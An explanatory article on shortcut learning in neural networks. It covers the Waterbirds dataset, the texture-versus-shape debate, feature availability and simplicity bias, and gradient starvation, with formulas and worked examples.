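# Which features neural networks and learned policies rely on when their inputs shift

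## Features, shortcuts and distribution shift

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. To train it, the designer supplies example inputs with the right outputs, and a loss, which is a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong and close to zero when they are right. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats the process many times. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L(w) is the average loss and η is the step size. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its answers, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the inputs that lowers the loss.

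A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A policy is a learned rule that maps observations to actions, such as moves in a video game or movements of a robot arm, and it usually learns from a reward or from recordings of a human demonstrator. Unlike a classifier's outputs, a policy's actions change what it observes next. Both have the same difficulty, which is that training inputs tend to contain several patterns that predict the right output, and a network can lower its loss or raise its reward by using any of them.

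### Water birds and land birds

Waterbirds, a set of doctored bird photographs, has become a standard illustration. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against a land background.

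A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the output, and the Waterbirds images have at least two, the shape of the bird and the background. Shape is the core feature, the one the designer wants the network to use, and it remains predictive wherever the bird is. The background is a shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in training but stops doing so when birds appear in unusual places. Many papers call this a "spurious feature". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous, but notes that "spurious" more often refers to accidents of a badly constructed dataset and "shortcut" to features that models easily come to rely on. The paper also distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right training label (0.95 for the background in Waterbirds), from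 its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group failures that researchers had been reporting separately. One of their examples is a network that recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. Another is a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and then made reasonable guesses based on how common pneumonia was there.

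Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and that this is why so many experiments use partly artificial images, such as coloured digits. In an ordinary photograph, it is hard to separate an object's texture from its shape. In Waterbirds, the experimenters added the backgrounds themselves, so they know what each one is and can swap it for another.

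Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs met in training and those met in use. For Waterbirds the relevant shift is a change in how often bird and background match. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe shifts of this sort as a change in the mixture of environments from which the data come, and the arithmetic is simple. Let m be the share of test images in which the background matches the bird. Then

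accuracy = m × (accuracy on matching images) + (1 − m) × (accuracy on mismatched images).

A rule that uses only the background gets every matching image right and every mismatched image wrong, so its accuracy is m, the fraction of images whose background matches the bird. A rule that uses only the bird's shape is equally accurate on both kinds of image, so its accuracy doesn't depend on m.

| Rule | 95% of backgrounds match | 50% match (random) | 5% match (reversed) |
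|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape, always read correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape, misread one time in twenty | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The bottom row is troubling because a network that identifies birds by shape, with occasional errors, gets the same score on familiar data as a network that does not use the bird at all. Their scores differ by 45 points when the backgrounds are random and by 90 points when the match between bird and background is reversed.

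### Why the training loss does not decide between the rules

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for each image, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that splits its probability evenly between two labels has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per image. If bird and background agree in 95% of images, a network that uses only the background, and gives 95% probability to the label it suggests, has an average loss of 0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05), or about 0.20. Using the background alone therefore removes roughly 70% of the loss. A perfect shape rule would remove the rest, but about three quarters of that further reduction would come from the one image in twenty where bird and background disagree.

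Even that difference can vanish without the network learning to recognise birds in general, because a large network can fit each exception through details peculiar to that photograph. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 100% accuracy on the training images, including those with the rarest combination of bird and background. The training loss is then close to zero and no longer indicates which rule is better.

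In some datasets, different features predict the label equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The network could solve this task equally well by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing it on held-out images with the same arrangement would not show which of these it used. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers broke the link between location and shape.

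D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its general name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the best possible predictor for the training data has to use the shortcut. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph does not contain, so any network that ignored the ink would have done worse on that dataset.

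Under a structural conflict, a predictor must lose some performance on the training distribution to behave better in use, and only different data or a different objective will help. Under underspecification, some predictor behaves well in use and performs just as well on the training distribution, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Waterbirds is much closer to underspecification, since the bird is visible in every image and is nearly always enough to determine the right answer.

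Something other than the loss must then determine which features the network relies on. One candidate is the network's architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have used the location shortcut that their fully connected network found. Another candidate is chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that training procedures that differ only in their random seed can produce predictors that use different shortcuts.

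### What a network represents and what it relies on

A network trained on Waterbirds turns each image into a long list of internal numbers, its representation, and a final layer turns those numbers into an answer. The representation may well contain information about the background that the final layer hardly uses. The network relies on a feature to the extent that its answer changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. A fair amount of confusion in the literature comes from treating the information in a representation as if the network relied on all of it.

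Decoding is the standard way to find out what a representation contains. The experimenter freezes the trained network, attaches a new linear output layer, and trains only that layer to predict a chosen feature. For Waterbirds, one could take a network trained to classify the bird and train a new layer to classify the background. If the new layer succeeds on new images, the network's representation contains information about the background that a linear layer can extract.

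Being able to decode a feature from a network is weak evidence that the network relies on it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of a large letter made up of many copies of a smaller letter. They could decode either letter with more than 60% accuracy, against 4.3% for guessing, from an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition architecture, whose random weights had not learned to rely on anything. After a network was trained on one feature, the others generally became harder to decode than before training, but they stayed above chance.

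Failure to decode a feature is somewhat more informative than success. In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks an easy feature and a difficult one, and could decode the difficult feature reliably only when behavioural tests showed that the network was using it. More flexible, non-linear decoders did not recover much more. Still, a failed decoder shows only that this kind of decoder could not find the feature, not that the information is absent.

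If the core feature is noisy, the statistically optimal classifier for the training data will also use the shortcut, so some reliance on it is not necessarily a fault. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure a network's reliance by testing the network on a grid of 900 inputs that covers the combinations of the two features, then subtract the reliance that the optimal classifier would show. They use the word "bias" only for the remainder.

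### Conflict tests

The most direct way to test which feature a model relies on is to give it an input in which two features suggest different answers. In one such conflict test, the input is a waterbird on a forest background. A model that answers "waterbird" has followed the bird's shape, while one that answers "landbird" has followed the background. The best-known version uses image stylisation to put the texture of one object onto the shape of another. Geirhos and colleagues show a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classified as an elephant. Experiments with such images led to the widely repeated claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture, whereas people rely on shape.

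That claim now looks doubtful, for reasons that bear on conflict tests in general. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the feature that decides a network's answer when two features conflict isn't necessarily the one it relies on. In the stylised images, texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they scrambled the overall shape by shuffling large pieces of the image. It kept only 28% when they shuffled smaller pieces, which destroys local shape such as the outline of an ear. On the same test, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

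Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise a different problem with the usual score, which divides the number of answers that follow shape by the number that follow either shape or texture. Because the score is a ratio, a network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% scores the same as one that manages 80% and 20%, though the first barely recognises either. The standard test also tends to consider only a short list of labels. When Kim and colleagues allowed the full list, convolutional networks' average accuracy on the stylised images fell from 20% to 4% for shape and from 30% to 21% for texture, so most of their answers matched neither.

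Kim and colleagues do not regard the removal method as a full solution, and criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still using relative measures. In any test that scrambles images, some of the lost accuracy may also come from the unfamiliar appearance of the images more than from the loss of shape, since a photograph cut into small shuffled squares looks like nothing in the training set. A conflict test shows which feature the network follows for a given pair of features at a given strength, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the network depends on either.

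### Shuffling one feature

Shuffling comes closer to measuring dependence. The experimenter randomly reassigns one feature across the test images, so that it no longer carries information about the label, and leaves everything else unchanged. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues formally define the resulting score as randomised accuracy in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). With two equally common labels, a network that relies exclusively on the shuffled feature falls to 50%, and a network that ignores it keeps its original score. For Waterbirds, this means randomly reassigning the backgrounds, as in the middle column of the table above.

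Shah and colleagues applied the test to images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle. Zero always appears above a car and one above a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits and did not change when they shuffled the vehicles, so the networks were using only the digits. Neither decoding nor accuracy on ordinary test images could have shown this.

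The effect of backgrounds is harder to measure in real photographs, because cutting and pasting also damages the image. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and swapped their backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% with random backgrounds. The 6-point gap between the last two scores can be attributed to misleading background information, and most of the rest of the drop presumably comes from the editing. Attributing the whole 20-point drop to the background would have overstated the effect threefold. As a related control, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) removes the scene entirely and places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds to isolate what a network gets from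 the object itself.

Shuffling can understate how much a network relies on a feature when another feature carries the same information. If a network can recognise a duck from either its bill or its feet, shuffling only the bills or only the feet will hardly change its accuracy, even though it needs one of the two. The test also requires someone to know which feature to shuffle and to be able to move it between examples without changing anything else, which is much easier for a pasted background than for the tone of a paragraph.

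### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy requires only labels, not the edited inputs that both tests above need. The experimenter divides the test set by every combination of label and shortcut value, computes accuracy separately in each group, and reports the lowest. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each type of bird on each type of background. A rule that uses only the background scores 0%, because it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Average accuracy can hide this failure. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy on new images, weighted to match the training proportions, but 60.0% in the worst group. Images whose background doesn't match the bird carry only 5% of the weight in that average, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers it by only two points.

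The gap between 97.3% and 60.0% is strong evidence that these networks relied on the background. The gap would be much larger if they had relied on the background alone, so they must also have used the birds to some extent.

A low score in one group does not by itself show the cause. The group may contain species that are harder to recognise, or its labels may be wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels. The same paper tests what happens when the mix of images inside a minority group changes, for instance because different species appear in it. It reports a drop of about 34.7% for one training method that had done slightly better than its rivals on the original data. A good worst-group score may therefore not hold when the images within a group change.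 Someone also has to define the groups beforehand, so a network that relies on a shortcut nobody has thought of, such as the blurred edge left by pasting, can do well in all four groups and still fail on ordinary photographs of birds.

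## What makes one feature easier to use than another

Networks trained on Waterbirds use the background to predict the label, even though the bird is a better predictor. If they relied on features according to predictivity alone, they would make little use of the background. Hermann and colleagues attribute the extra reliance to availability, which is how easy a feature is to extract. To study it, they built datasets in which they could vary a feature's availability without changing how well it predicts the label.

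### A dataset with two adjustable features

Their generator picks a label y, either +1 or −1, and then draws two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred at μ when the label is +1 and at −μ when it is −1, so the sign of the number tends to match the label. The larger μ is, the less the two curves overlap and the more predictive the feature becomes:

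predictivity = P(sign(z) = y) = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2)),

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing areas under a bell curve. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. The two numbers are also correlated within each class, with a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. The generator multiplies each one by a random direction w in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor α, then adds the results to make the input x:

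x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

A large α can represent a feature that has a wide range of values or appears in many places in the input. The generator adds no noise after amplification, so anyone who knew the two directions could recover both numbers exactly, even if α were tiny. Amplification therefore makes a feature more prominent without changing the information the input contains about the label.

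The other way to change a feature's availability is nesting, in which the generator passes the feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. Each layer mixes the 100 values and squashes them with an S-shaped function (tanh). The input still contains the feature, but a network has to undo more transformations to extract it.

### Measuring shortcut bias

After training a network, Hermann and colleagues test it on their grid of feature combinations and compare its answers with the sign of each feature. If ŷ is the network's answer, coded as 1 or 0, and n is the number of test inputs, then

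reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

A feature's predictivity alone does not determine its weight in the optimal classifier. Suppose the core feature is 90% predictive, the shortcut is 85% predictive, and their correlation within each class is 0.6. The optimal classifier is then a weighted sum in which the core feature has about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. If the shortcut's predictivity falls to about 78%, its optimal weight is zero. It still predicts the label far better than chance, but it adds no information beyond the core feature.

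### When availability outweighs predictivity

The default network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. When the two features were equally predictive, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied mainly on the shortcut even though the core feature was more predictive.

Hermann and colleagues found that shortcut bias rose as they added layers to a network, using a fixed dataset in which the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as strongly as the core feature. Networks with linear activations, which can only compute a weighted sum of their inputs, had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both features had the same amplitude, networks relied too much on the one behind fewer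 layers of scrambling.

In images, an object's area is a natural counterpart of amplification. The researchers drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours to encode the two features, with the circle as the shortcut. They then trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images in which the circle covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square. The bias towards the circle grew with its area, and a circle four times as large as the square produced a bias even when it was less predictive. This may partly explain why networks rely so much on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

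Hermann and colleagues then returned to Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive and varying how often the background matched it. As the match became more reliable, accuracy on mismatched images fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. By itself, this is somewhat circular evidence for availability, which here just means whatever predictivity fails to explain. The follow-up experiments are more convincing. Networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, and when the background had patches deleted, was turned grey, was blurred or had noise added. These changes are less clean than amplification, because blurring or partly deleting a forest also removes information that identifies it as a forest. But they show that something besides the match rate affects reliance.

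### The neural tangent kernel account

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to how very wide networks learn, to explain why a nonlinear network is sensitive to amplification when a linear one is not. The kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how much training on input x′ changes the output for input x. As the network gets wider, its predictions after training approach those of a regression that uses only this kernel. These predictions can then be split into a few basic patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions.

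For a two-layer linear network on their data, there is only one such pattern, a weighted sum of the inputs. In their analysis, rescaling a feature multiplies the whole prediction by a constant and leaves its form unchanged. For a ReLU network there are two patterns, one linear and one curved, and rescaling a feature changes the proportions in which they combine. The researchers write ζ₁ and ζ₂ for how sensitive the prediction is to rescaling each feature, and derive

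|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = C (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²),

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications, μ₁ and μ₂ are the distances that determine predictivity, and C is positive. Only the last bracket can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. If the core feature is 90% predictive, a shortcut that is 85% predictive overtakes it at about 1.24 times the amplification, and one that is only 60% predictive overtakes it at about five times.

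These thresholds are not reliable predictions for real networks, because the derivation assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and treats each class as a tight cluster. The last assumption fits the experiments poorly, because overlap between classes makes a feature less than perfectly predictive. The two sensitivities also first differ in their ninth derivative, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but the theorem supports this only for one simplified kind of network. The evidence for deeper networks comes from the experiments.

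### Features that are easy to read before training

Amplification and nesting are useful when the experimenter controls how the input is made. For ordinary images, Hermann and Lampinen propose estimating how easy a feature is to use by how well a linear layer can decode it from the network before any training. They tested this on generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

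They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on colour and shape represented colour much more clearly than shape, and those trained on shape and texture represented shape more clearly than texture. This order was the same as before training. In some layers, the less clearly represented property became harder to decode than it had been with random weights, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

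An easy feature can also displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each string contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract. The second half contained an XOR feature, which depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither condition alone predicts its value. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, while the easy feature's match rate varied. When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the network used the XOR feature, but when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the XOR feature.

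Decoding features from an untrained network takes little compute, and Hermann and Lampinen recommend it for predicting which features a network might use. The evidence that it predicts this is still fairly limited, consisting mainly of matching orderings across a handful of artificial features. The orderings also depend on the shapes and textures in the dataset. In their images shape ranked above texture, whereas the best-known claim about networks trained on photographs is that they favor texture over shape.

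### Equally valid cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared more features at once and tried to explain why networks favour some over others. They adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes. In their training images of simple objects, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict which of three labels was correct. They then tested the networks on every combination of the four features. A network that relied only on colour would score 100% when the researchers marked its answers by colour, and 33.3% when they marked them by shape, size or orientation.

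A fully connected network, a small residual network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer (which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine them) all relied overwhelmingly on colour when trained from ten random starting points. ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was no longer one of the matching cues, size became dominant.

The results on photographs of faces were less clear-cut. Networks relied on ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but these three features did not fully explain their answers. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that the dataset does not annotate. The order matters for fairness because it suggests that a network will tend to rely on ethnicity when it matches the label as well as other features do.

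The researchers' explanation is that many weight settings fit the training images perfectly while using different cues. If the settings that use colour take up most of the space of such solutions, training from a random start is likely to end in one of them. To estimate the relative sizes, they first forced networks to use a particular cue by training them on data in which only that cue gave the label. They then changed the weights by a random amount, retrained on data in which all the cues agreed, and recorded how large the change could be before the network stopped using its original cue. Networks that used colour went back to it even after large changes, while the others gradually switched to colour. The researchers also traced paths of almost zero loss from a network that used colour to one that used orientation. Networks along the path continued to use colour until close to the orientation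 end.

To explain why colour takes up so much of the space, Scimeca and colleagues turn to a result from algorithmic information theory. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability p(f) of getting a particular function f roughly satisfies

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore exponentially rare. K(f) can't be computed, so the researchers used a substitute, the number of weights in the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise the labels for a cue with less than 1% error.

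| Cue | Weights needed to memorise the labels | Order of preference in ResNet20 | Order by size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the cues by complexity gives exactly the same order as ranking them by preference. Ranking them by size of region gives the same order except that the size and shape cues are swapped. With only four cues, this is suggestive at best. The complexity measure also uses the same family of networks whose preferences it is meant to explain, so it may reflect what is easy for a ResNet more than what is simple in general. The formula describes randomly chosen weights, whereas gradient descent moves through the weight space in a particular direction. The experiment with disturbed weights does involve training, but it covers only the areas around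 a few solutions.

The argument also doesn't explain the effect of amplification. Multiplying a feature by 64 hardly changes the length of the shortest program that reads it, yet networks in Hermann and colleagues' experiments relied on the feature more when it was amplified. So a feature's availability seems to depend on at least two things, how simple the function that extracts it is and how strong its signal is in the input. Signal strength probably matters because it affects how quickly a network learns to use a feature, and a feature learned early can slow the learning of others (gradient starvation).

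### Texture and shape in photographs

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started the long dispute over whether convolutional networks use shape or texture with their paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 conflict images in 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

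They explained this by arguing that ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn the overall shape of an object. A modified ResNet-50 that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to piece together an outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these pictures was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict images, so the architecture can use shape. But repainting removes both the predictivity of texture and its prominence, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two had made ResNet-50 follow texture in the first place.

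Some of the texture preference comes from how the conflict images were made. Burgert and colleagues object that texture also fills the background, and the experiment with circles and squares strengthens their objection, since covering more pixels makes a feature more available. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake in which models increasingly classified by shape as the background texture faded. Burgert and colleagues add that the borrowed textures carried colour and pieces of outline with them. They also note that people in the 2018 study answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

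The researchers' own removal test has a weakness too, because it reduced local shape more than texture. In their checks on 800 ImageNet pictures, smoothing much like the test's left about half of the measured texture, while scrambling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. A fairer comparison would reduce both equally, but this is hard because the stronger filters they tried also damaged shape as they removed more texture. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them.

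The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2018 study defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of small bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count much of what identifies a bottle as local shape. Their standard ResNet-50 also didn't depend heavily on the overall layout of the object. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies mostly on small patterns, whether these are called texture or local shape, and uses the overall outline less than people do.

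Kim and colleagues tried to measure networks' preference for texture over shape with cleaner images. They collected 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (such as clocks) and ten mainly by texture (such as strawberries), and produced images that contained only shape or only texture. They scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all possible labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old conflict images. People also agreed far more about what the new texture images showed. But these images contain no conflict, so the test measures what a network can recognise from each feature alone. The balanced result may also be partly due to the categories, which the researchers chose so that both kinds would be easy to recognise.

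In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) still describe current vision models as relying mainly on local texture, in line with the original view.

Networks seem unlikely to have a general preference for either feature, because what they rely on changes with the data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch with the same basic method on medical and satellite images. The medical networks depended heavily on colour, and the satellite networks lost much more accuracy than the others when texture was smoothed away. Fields and residential areas have distinctive surfaces but no standard outline, so texture identifies them better than shape does.

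### Models trained on images and text

Many newer vision systems learn from pictures together with text. CLIP, for example, learns to match photographs with their captions. When Burgert and colleagues scrambled local shape, a CLIP model kept 75.8% of its accuracy, almost the same as people did. They suggest that captions push a model towards features that people use. However, two transformers trained on images alone came close, at 73.0% and 71.3%, and CLIP was also trained on a different amount of data. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in versions of CLIP and also in DINOv2, a family of models that learns from images without captions, so text may help but doesn't seem to be necessary.

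A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) found that such models tend to identify objects by shape more than an image network does by itself. Asking about texture moved answers towards texture without much loss of accuracy, while asking about shape changed little, probably because the models already used shape by default. The image network must therefore pass on some information about both features, and the prompt partly determines which one decides the answer. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifted them from texture towards shape, but it measured this with conflict images, which are open to the objections above.

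Written words can be more available to vision language models than colour, which dominated in the experiments with simple objects. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test, in which a colour word such as "red" may be printed in blue ink. CLIP, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and several other models overwhelmingly favoured the word over the ink colour. The paper traces this to the models' internal representations, which encoded the word more strongly. Shifting a representation towards a different word reliably changed the model's preference, while shifting it towards an ink colour had less effect. Models trained on captioned pictures from the web learn to connect images with words from many examples, unlike a small network trained from scratch on coloured shapes. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer systems may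 behave differently.

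## How gradient updates let one feature crowd out another

Networks rely more on an amplified feature even though amplification adds no information about the label. This happens because an example produces a large gradient, and so changes the weights substantially, only while the network misclassifies it or classifies it correctly with little confidence. Once the network can classify the example confidently from one feature, the example does little to improve the network's use of any other. Researchers call this gradient starvation, and a model with only two weights can show it.

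### A model with two weights

Suppose that every example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two features that always agree with it. The strong feature x₁ equals 3y and the weak feature x₂ equals y. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers with its sign. The margin m is the score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Here it is the same for every example:

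m = 3w₁ + w₂

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−m)). With step size η, one step of gradient descent adds these amounts to the weights:

change in w₁ = η × 3g

change in w₂ = η × 1g

where g = 1/(1 + e^m)

The quantity g is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so g starts at 0.5, and w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂. The model multiplies each weight by its feature, and the strong feature is three times as large as the weak one, so it contributes nine times as much to the margin.

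| Margin | Gradient left, compared with the start | Contribution of strong feature | Contribution of weak feature | Training time (steps × η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 15.2 |

At a margin of 5, the model is more than 99% confident in every correct answer. If the strong feature points the wrong way on a test example, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model gives about 98% probability to the wrong label. If the weak feature points the wrong way instead, the margin is still 4.5 − 0.5 = +4.

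The weak feature isn't hard to learn by itself, since a model trained on it alone for the same time (15.2) would reach a margin of about 2.6. With the strong feature present, the weak one contributes 2.6 only when the total margin reaches 26, which takes more than a billion times as long because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. More training wouldn't fix the reversed example either, because the strong feature always contributes nine times as much as the weak one.

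Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for a case in which every example in a class contains one feature and only a fraction also contain another. The rarer feature gets fewer updates, and those updates shrink quickly because the network soon classifies the same examples well from the common feature.

### When scale matters to a linear model

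Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks showed little shortcut bias even when the shortcut was heavily amplified. The two-weight model is also linear, but it gives a different result because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap.

When classes overlap, no weighted sum of the features classifies every example correctly. Scaling up all the weights eventually raises the loss, because the model becomes more confident in its mistakes, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. A feature's scale doesn't affect its contribution at that minimum, because dividing the feature by three and tripling its weight gives the same scores and loss. Gradient descent adjusts the weight of a larger-scale feature faster, so the model may depend too much on that feature if training stops early, but the effect of scale disappears with enough training.

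In the two-weight example, the classes are separable: some weighted sum classifies every example correctly. Doubling the weights in such a sum always lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite minimum. The weights keep growing, and their ratio determines how the model classifies each input. Gradient descent tends towards the ratio that gives the largest margin for a given size of the weights. This ratio depends on the scale of the features, because a larger feature adds more margin for the same weight.

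Large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks did on Waterbirds, so the separable case is often more relevant. A flexible network may even make overlapping classes separable by memorising the exceptions. This could account for some of the bias that Hermann and colleagues found in nonlinear networks, although their explanation doesn't depend on it.

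### The general theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of the result for very wide networks. They used the same neural tangent kernel approximation as Hermann and colleagues, in which the network's output is a linear function of its weights. Their analysis starts from a matrix with one row for each training example and one column for each weight. An entry records how much a small change in that weight would raise the example's margin. A standard factorisation (the singular value decomposition) splits this matrix into separate patterns:

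matrix = U S Vᵀ

Each pattern counts as a feature. S lists the strength s of each feature, and U records how much of each feature every example contains. The network's response z to a feature is the sum of its margins on all the examples, weighted by how much of the feature each one contains. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, strengthening feature 1 makes the trained network respond less to feature 2.

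The theorem's inequality holds for two features of unequal strength, each found mainly in its own group of examples. Examples of the weaker feature also contain a little of the stronger one. This overlap is essential because it lets the network use the stronger feature to reduce the loss on examples from which it would otherwise have learned the weaker one.

The proof also assumes two classes and cross-entropy loss with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, separable data would have no finite optimum at which to measure the response. To simplify the equations, the researchers assumed that the remaining errors and the overlap are both small. They checked the result numerically on two data points with a larger overlap, keeping one feature's strength at 2 and raising the other's from 2 to 6. The response to the strengthened feature rose, while the response to the other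 fell.

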